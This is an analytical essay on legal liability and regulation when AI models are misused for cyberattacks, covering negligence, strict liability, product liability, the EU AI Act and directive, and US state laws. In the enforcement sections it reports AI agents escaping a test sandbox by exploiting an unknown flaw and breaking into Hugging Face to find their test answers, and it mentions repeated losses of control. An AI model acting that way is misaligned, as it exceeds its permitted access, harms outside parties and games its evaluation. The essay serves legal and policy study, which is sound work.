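In Case 1, the provider probably wins if it had ordinary safeguards. It had no warning about the customer, whose requests to test passwords resembled those of honest professionals. The hospital's best argument is that the model should have refused to help with the ransom demand. Even if a jury agreed, that failure did not cause the break-in or most of the clean-up, because the attacker already had the records by then. The hospital would have a stronger case if the provider had no monitoring and could have cheaply detected the intrusion while it was under way.

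A negligence rule changes the outcome most in Case 2. The hospital need not prove that the provider wanted the attack or was nearly certain of it. Failing to open an alert may be enough to make the provider liable if a careful company would have opened it and closed the account in time. But the provider could still win if it had investigated the alert properly, for example if a reviewer had asked for the hospital's written permission and reasonably believed a convincing forgery.

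In Case 3, a court must judge the provider's care as of the day the weights were published. The provider would probably win if models of similar ability were already available for download, because one more would have added little risk. It would be more likely to lose if its model was far better at hacking than any other open-weight model and it published the weights without testing the model or first giving defenders time to prepare. Even then, a court might find no duty, as in *Hamilton*, because the provider could not control what strangers did next. It may be easier to show that the stranger who removed the safeguards was careless, unless the altered version had a good research purpose, but the hospital would first have to identify that person.

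## The view that providers should pay without proof of fault

Under a negligence rule, a careful provider owes nothing, so the hospital pays for any attack that the provider's reasonable precautions failed to stop. Supporters of strict liability think the provider should pay instead, because it chose to offer the model and profits from it, while the hospital had no say in that choice. The hospital would still have to prove that the model caused its losses, but not that the provider was careless.

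### The case for making careful providers pay

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized Illinois SB 3444, has argued for strict liability in a series of articles. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil's main complaint about negligence law is that courts examine too few of the defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI companies, asking whether they followed established safety practices but not whether they should have released the model at all. A developer that did the standard testing would then probably owe nothing if someone got around its safeguards and ran a huge internet scam, even if its engineers had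 known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

The victims of such a scam have no other way to influence the developer. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that customers can leave a company whose product harms them, but third parties can't. He also thinks liability works well when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that question before writing a rule, whereas a company under strict liability can act on its own judgment and will pay little if it is right.

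Much of this view rests on the theory of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Negligence law makes people more careful in how they do something, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do. Suppose a provider wants to offer a hacking agent to anyone with a credit card. After taking every reasonable precaution, it expects to make $3 million in profit, while criminals who use the agent will cause $5 million in losses. Under negligence law, if a court would consider those precautions enough, the provider can launch the agent and keep the $3 million without paying for the damage. Under strict liability, it would lose $2 million, so it would drop the agent or sell it only to customers it had checked.

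Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can also cover the decision to launch. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take, even with good warnings. A jury could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. He found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers claim that they took reasonable precautions, which is what a negligence trial examines. This weakens Weil's argument but doesn't defeat it, because a jury will more readily find a developer negligent for omitting a safeguard than for launching a product at all.

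The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants strict liability partly because fault is hard to judge. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, urged the EU to adopt it for general-purpose systems. She argued that claimants can't see how a company built and tested its model, and that judges have no accepted standard of care to apply. Experts can explain a technology to judges in patent cases, but even they struggle to explain why a large model produced a particular answer. She also complained that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto the smaller companies that build on their models.

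The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, is narrower. It imposes liability only on developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and only for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Illinois SB 3444 used similar thresholds to protect developers from liability instead.

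Under the bill, any frontier developer that contributed to the model could have to pay the full amount, and could then seek a share from the others. Cloud hosts, universities, end users and businesses that deploy the model would not be liable. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions.

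The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, mentions a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, so the institute clearly has misuse in mind. But the bill has no rule for when a user's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, and developers would certainly argue that it does. An attack on one hospital would probably qualify only if the state's public health depended on that hospital, as it might on an island.

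### Disasters that would bankrupt the provider

Strict liability works badly when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage with the cheaper release and $1 trillion with the safer one. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might save the company by persuading a jury that it had been careful.

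Weil's answer is punitive damages, which courts normally use to punish outrageous behavior. When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would make the developer pay for the risk of the catastrophe too. Suppose releasing a model creates a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion attack on power grids, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same weakness will also cause about 100 smaller attacks, the developer would pay an extra $10 million in each victim's lawsuit, and so would pay for the whole risk while it still had the money.

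The method depends on having enough near misses. Weil calculates that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times if ten occur. He acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts have never based punitive damages on harm that did not happen. Courts also generally require malice or recklessness, so a company that was careful, or merely careless, would not have to pay punitive damages.

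Trout (2024) expects judges' estimates of such risks to be improvised and to vary widely. Companies might then protect themselves better by investing in lawyers than in safety. He notes that governments have usually dealt with uninsurable risks by acting as the insurer of last resort. His criticism seems right for most hacking cases. A jury could determine what one hospital lost, but would have little basis for deciding how close the model the attacker used had come to shutting down a country's power supply.

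### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for some activities, and Weil wants them to do the same for frontier AI. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving fails the second because so many people do it.

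Supporters can say that training a frontier model is uncommon, since only a few companies can afford the computing. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities. The first test, whether the risk remains even if everyone is careful, is a bigger problem in misuse cases. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* defends the "ultrahazardous" label by pointing to this remaining risk, as when a blast throws debris somewhere unexpected. But an extortionist is not being careful, and most of the danger of downstream misuse would disappear if every user behaved lawfully.

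Courts have declined to hold sellers strictly liable for much the same reason. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to the maker of a handgun used in a crime, because the danger has to come from the activity itself and not from improper use of the product. Strict liability for blasting likewise falls on the contractor who sets off the dynamite and not normally on the company that sold it.

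The provider of a hosted model does more than sell it. Its own computers do the work that the attacker requests, so the hospital could compare the provider to the contractor. Another person's crime doesn't always rule out strict liability either. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide a theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable for the damage. But a model that drafts emails and fixes software isn't dangerous wherever someone keeps it, as explosives are, so a court would have to stretch the doctrine a long way to cover it. A legislature could instead declare that strict liability applies, as the Future of Life Institute proposes.

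Even legislators who favor strict liability may exclude criminal misuse. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make a developer liable without fault when its model does something that would be a tort if a person did it. The victim would have to prove that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the wrong or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill suits a case in which an agent starts stealing identities after an innocent user asks it to set up a profitable business, but it doesn't help the hospital, because the extortionist intended the attack.

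### Defective design in American law

Product liability may be a more realistic way for the hospital to avoid proving carelessness. The hospital would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product, and the rulings that Ramakrishnan collects are mixed. In the Character.AI suit that later settled, the judge treated a chatbot as a product. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025, but a California judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms are not products.

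The hospital would then have to show that the design was defective. States use two main tests for this. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing the design with a reasonable alternative. California lets plaintiffs use either test. Under the second, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

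The consumer-expectations test is the stricter test for companies, but it is poorly suited to deliberate misuse. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate allegedly used in the bomb, arguing that the company could have made the fertilizer harder to detonate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court replied that the ordinary consumer of fertilizer is a farmer, and that nothing suggested the product was less safe than a farmer would expect. The ordinary customer of a coding agent is a programmer, who probably has no expectation about whether it would write a ransom note.

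A hospital could do better under the risk-utility test. It might argue that the provider should have trained its model to refuse to calculate a ransom from a victim's financial accounts, since this would inconvenience hardly any honest customers. The hospital would have more trouble arguing that the model should have refused to help with the break-in itself, because a model that refused to test passwords would be useless to real security testers. These arguments are close to those in a negligence trial, a similarity Ramakrishnan notes about the risk-utility test generally. The limits on claims for purely financial loss often apply here too.

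Holding companies strictly liable when their safeguards fail could also discourage them from adding any. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax". American law imposes strict liability when a product malfunctions by failing to do what its maker clearly intended. On that reading, a filter intended to block harmful content malfunctions every time something harmful gets through. A provider whose filter stopped 99 of 100 ransom notes might then be strictly liable for the other one, while a competitor with no filter could argue that its model worked as designed. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the whole design was reasonable, but that would hardly be strict liability.

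### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether models are products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, developers would be liable for negligent design, including poor testing, and for inadequate warnings, but strictly liable for a system in a defective condition.

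According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue. A hospital might have to argue that it counts as an individual. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. It would treat a deployer as a developer if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it contrary to its intended use. The extortionist would therefore be liable as if he had built the model, and the stranger who removed its safeguards might be too. The court could also hold the original developer responsible if both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm.

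The bill would also require a foreign developer, before offering its system in the United States, to appoint a representative there to accept lawsuits. If a developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the victim could sue a deployer instead. An American software firm that built an agent on a Chinese open-weight model might therefore have to pay for harm caused by that model's defects.

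The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* records no later progress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Unlike Congress, the EU has already acted, replacing its 1985 product liability directive with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The new directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. A model released in November 2026 would be outside the new directive unless the provider later changed it so much that it legally counted as a new product.

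Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, while American courts are still arguing over whether it is one. The preamble adds that software counts whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. However, information does not count as a product. A provider might argue that a malicious program written by its model is mere information, but the claimant could answer that the defective product was the model.

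Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and any relevant safety rules. If the maker keeps control of the product after release, the court can also consider what the product was like later. This rule suits hosted models, which providers update while people are using them. Article 11 normally excuses a company if the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was software under its control.

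Claimants also get help with evidence. Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, but the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, a court presumes that the product was defective if the company withholds that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

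Liability under the directive isn't entirely strict. A company can avoid it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. That defense would rarely help with jailbreaks, which the industry has known about for years.

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would probably cover a university group that published a model for research, but probably not a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, because giving a product away can still be a commercial activity. Some open-weight models may also not count as open-source software, because their licenses restrict what users may do. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for the model's defects.

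National parliaments must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. In December 2025, the German government approved a bill to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. Countries generally can't make the rules stricter or weaker, but they may deny companies the defense based on scientific knowledge, as Finland and Luxembourg have long done. If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient can't use the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

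### Whether criminal misuse can make a model defective

The directive's treatment of misuse is probably its most important limit in hacking cases. Under Recital 31 of the preamble, foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving predictably. Extorting a hospital, though foreseeable, is hardly reasonable. Recital 46 similarly describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

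A claimant could answer that recitals help to interpret a law but can't override its articles. Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and foreseeable use is only one of them. The test is also what the public is entitled to expect, and people might reasonably expect a popular chatbot not to plan an extortion. Recital 46 discusses foreseeable use in connection with obvious malfunctions, so a court might give it less weight elsewhere. These arguments are respectable, but a court would have to accept that a product can be defective because it did what a criminal asked, and the directive seems to have been written with accidents in mind.

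Under Article 13, a company's liability does not shrink because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of a person who exploits a security flaw. But the claimant must prove a defect before this rule matters, and in the preamble's example the defective product is the one the hacker broke into. The article therefore fits a claim against the company that sold the hospital its insecure login software better than a claim against the company whose model found the flaw.

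### What the directive leaves uncompensated

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital itself cannot. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own, so the directive covers very little of the harm from a typical ransomware attack.

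| Loss | Could someone claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The hospital's ransom payment, clean-up costs and lost income | No, because the hospital is not a natural person |
| Patient records that the attacker encrypts or deletes on the hospital's systems | No, because the hospital uses the data professionally |
| Patient records that the attacker publishes | Not for the leak alone |
| A patient's condition worsens because the hospital postpones surgery | Yes |
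| A patient develops a medically recognized psychological illness after the attacker threatens to publish their records | Yes |
| The attack spreads to a nurse's home computer and destroys family photos | Yes, unless the nurse can restore them at no cost |

In the last three rows, the person would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused the harm. Patients can seek compensation for leaked records under data protection law, but often from the hospital, which was responsible for protecting those records. The hospital could still sue the provider under national fault law, which the directive leaves in place.

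### Benefits that the provider does not capture

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a company pay for all the harm its product does, although the company earns only part of the benefit. In the earlier example, a hacking agent earned its provider $3 million and led to $5 million in losses. If the agent also helped honest users repair flaws, and this was worth another $4 million to them and to the people who depend on their systems, the launch would leave society $2 million better off. Under strict liability, however, the provider would still lose $2 million, so it would cancel the launch. He thinks something like this has happened with vaccines, some of which liability has probably driven off the market.

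Some judges have taken a stricter view. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack, one judge reasoned that a machine should not be used if its profits can't cover the damage it does. That rule is sensible if the owner receives nearly all the benefit, as the owner of a steam engine might, but it is a poor one for a general-purpose model because much of the benefit goes to others.

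Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and have the government reward the wider benefits separately. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, a $4 million subsidy would make the launch profitable again, and the provider would still have a full incentive to reduce the $5 million in losses.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not affect how the model responds to individual requests. If someone asks for code that could be misused, even a heavily subsidized provider saves money by refusing, since it might have to pay for a crime and gains almost nothing from an honest user's success. To change that, the government would have to reward particular answers to particular people. The subsidy reply is therefore convincing about whether companies should build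 these models, but much less convincing about which requests the models should fulfill.

A narrower rule might avoid some of this harm by applying strict liability only to dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan asks where the line would go. A model that can carry out a multi-step attack on critical infrastructure without human help seems to count as dangerous. Models that find flaws in complex software, or only in simple software, are harder to classify. He thinks these abilities differ only in how much risk they carry, and that a court weighing that risk against the benefits is applying negligence law. The Future of Life Institute avoids some of the problem by looking at how much harm occurred. But its bill also covers only models capable of causing a catastrophe, so courts would still have to decide which models those are.

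Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could also dramatically raise the cost of insurance and hurt the victims it is supposed to protect. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule for all AI and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation for different kinds of harm. That seems wise, because the case for strict liability is much stronger when a model harms someone on its own than when a criminal prompts it to help.

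### The three test cases

In Case 1, a general rule of strict liability would make the provider pay even though it had good safeguards and no warning about the customer. The hospital would have to show that the attacker needed the model, but not that better precautions would have stopped him. The hospital would have a weaker claim under existing American law. Courts would probably not treat the provider's business as abnormally dangerous, and a product claim might succeed over the ransom demand but not over the break-in. The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not apply to a loss this small. Under the EU directive, only an injured patient could sue, and recital 31 would make a defect hard to prove.

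The flag on the account in Case 2 makes little difference. Under a general strict rule, the provider would have to pay with or without it, although recklessly ignoring the flag might justify punitive damages. The flag also adds little to a product liability claim, which concerns the model's design, because the provider's mistake was to leave a suspicious customer's account open. The hospital could argue that monitoring is part of a hosted product, and that a system which raises alerts nobody reads is badly designed, but it would usually do better to claim negligence.

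Strict liability changes the result most in Case 3, where the other rules would usually not hold the provider liable. Under a general strict rule, a provider that chose to publish the weights would have to pay for an attack it could neither see nor stop. That would give companies a strong reason to keep powerful models on their own computers. But a company that published anyway would have no logs connecting its model to the crime, so the hospital might never learn whom to sue.

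The EU directive would exempt a non-commercial publisher. A commercial publisher could argue that the defect arose when a stranger removed the safeguards. An injured patient could reply that safeguards so easy to remove were defective from the start. The stranger would count as a manufacturer only if they supplied the altered model as part of a business, so a hobbyist who posted it for free would probably not be liable under the directive.

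## The view that public authorities should enforce the duty

Negligence and strict liability both depend on a victim who can identify the right company, pay lawyers and wait years for a verdict. People who favor public enforcement want legislators to define providers' duties in advance, and a regulator or attorney general to enforce them whether or not a victim sues. A provider could then be fined for failing to check what its model can do, even if nobody had yet used the model to break into a hospital's systems.

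### The case for acting before the harm

Victims of cyberattacks are scattered. Suppose one criminal uses a model to steal $5,000 from each of 2,000 small firms. The total loss is $10 million, but no firm would spend $100,000 on a lawsuit to recover $5,000, and most would never learn which model the criminal used. An official with the power to demand the provider's records could investigate all 2,000 thefts together.

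Steven Shavell, the economist whose theory supports strict liability, compared lawsuits with regulation in 1984. He thought regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would often avoid being sued. Lawsuits, in his view, work better when companies know more about their own risks than officials do. Lawsuits also cost less to run, because courts deal only with cases where something went wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

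Both of Shavell's reasons for regulating apply to cyber misuse. An attack on a power grid could do more damage than a provider has the assets to pay for, and attackers hide which model they used. His point about knowledge is harder to apply. A provider knows its model better than any official does, but a government may know more about the attackers, and it can combine reports from several companies. Combined reports would help with campaigns like the one against Latin American banks, in which the attackers' agents ran on models from at least three providers.

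### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly those with abilities advanced enough for harm to spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher.

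Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

The duty to reduce risks matters most for misuse, because a provider can't satisfy it just by publishing an honest description of the danger.

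A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way. Cyber offense is one of four risks that every signatory must examine, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code defines it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically or writing programs that exploit them.

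Before releasing a model, a signatory decides how much risk it will accept, tests whether the model exceeds that level, and sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The safeguards it should consider include filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, limiting access to vetted users, and holding back the weights at first. After release, it must keep watching for risks. If it learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must report the incident within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

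The words "large-scale" and "systemic" limit the scope of these duties. Extorting one hospital would not be a systemic risk. But the criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 case attacked 17 organizations in a month, and a regulator could reasonably treat a weakness that allows this as systemic when thousands of other customers could exploit it too.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that gives away a very capable model has the same Article 55 duties as one that sells access. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

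The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, access models to test them, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

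So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents broke into outside organizations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and asked how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

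Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, since it generally exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market. That dispute does not arise with downstream misuse, because the attacker uses a model the provider has already released.

The AI Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the duties of general-purpose providers. They also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. This rule should cover products such as Claude Code and Codex, and it spares their makers from dealing with 27 national authorities.

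A hacked hospital can't claim compensation under the AI Act. A provider's breach of the Act may still help an injured patient, since it can lead a court to presume under EU product liability law that the product was defective.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three are mainly about catastrophes, and New York's definitions largely follow California's.

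| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers |
| Which cyber harms count | Large-scale attacks that the model enables | Attacks with no meaningful human involvement that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property | Largely as in California |
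| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Code signatories must usually let independent evaluators test the model | Not required, but developers must disclose how they use them | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
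| Can a victim sue under it? | No | No, only the attorney general can | No, only the attorney general can |

Illinois SB 315 is similar to the other two laws and also applies to large frontier developers, but from 2028 it requires annual independent audits, which no other state does. Like the other two, it appears to leave enforcement to public officials. However, SB 53 lets employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting serious dangers, which may help a regulator that has trouble finding out what happens inside the company.

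The American definitions exclude most of the misuse that has happened, because criminals direct the attacks and the losses are far below $1 billion. SB 53 still somewhat affects ordinary misuse, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Filters and monitoring that a company builds to prevent a catastrophic cyberattack would probably catch some smaller ones.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

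The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have them in place at release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

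OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

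California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The disputed safeguards concerned a model that acts against its developer's wishes, not customers who misuse it, but a dispute about misuse monitoring would unfold similarly. When a law mainly requires a company to follow its own plan, the company's lawyers can argue about what the plan means, and the company may write a vaguer plan the next year.

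### The Hugging Face attack and *California v. OpenAI*

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains how they got out. The models were confined to a test environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service for downloading software libraries. They found and used a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

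Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it by itself. About 700 agents had taken part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. As KQED explains, nobody died or was injured, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

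On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two older and much broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint calls the company's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing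 misleading, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to give up any resulting profits, return money it obtained improperly, and pay $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty could be large, depending on what counts as one violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high, at $1,250 per violation, because the company had sent out so many misleading documents.

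OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company's steps since July have included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is a weak defense in court, since a practice can be unfair even if the whole industry shares it. The second could matter to a judge deciding whether any order is still necessary.

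### What the case could settle about misuse

No customer attacked Hugging Face, so the court won't need to decide whether a criminal's choices break the chain of causation between the provider's carelessness and the harm. The case could still affect liability for misuse by customers in several ways, most likely through the deception claim.

Companies that promise robust monitoring of their test agents usually also promise to watch for criminal customers. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that the false promise caused a particular break-in, which would be very hard for a hospital suing for its losses. If California wins on this point, providers will have good reason to check that their claims about misuse monitoring are true, although some may claim less instead.

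The nuisance claim is more ambitious. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous. An AI provider would reply that it never promoted hacking. If a court held that poor monitoring alone can be a nuisance, an attorney general could bring the same claim against a provider that routinely ignores flagged accounts. Courts in other states might not follow. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against gun companies, partly because the harm came from other people's crimes.

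California has already used its Unfair Competition Law in a case about crimes committed by strangers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* names Hyundai and Kia, which had sold cars without a common anti-theft device. Thieves had learned to start these cars within seconds. The carmakers' position is fairly close to an AI provider's, since they did not want anyone to steal the cars and could have made theft harder.

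A court order might also describe adequate monitoring, and lawyers for later victims would cite it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. None of this is certain, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts and the parties may settle.

Victims get little from the Unfair Competition Law directly. A private plaintiff who has lost money or property can ask for a court order or the return of money the defendant took, but not for damages. The hospital paid the provider nothing, so it has nothing to get back. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) therefore seeks only court orders. Nonprofits filed it against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before California filed its own suit.

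### Other investigations

Other states began looking into the Hugging Face attack before California sued. Alabama announced a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded information from OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

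Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the dangers of ChatGPT. The state combined its consumer-protection statute with claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A public authority can therefore make many of the same arguments as a private victim, and it can also subpoena evidence before filing suit, which a victim cannot do.

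### Objections to relying on regulators

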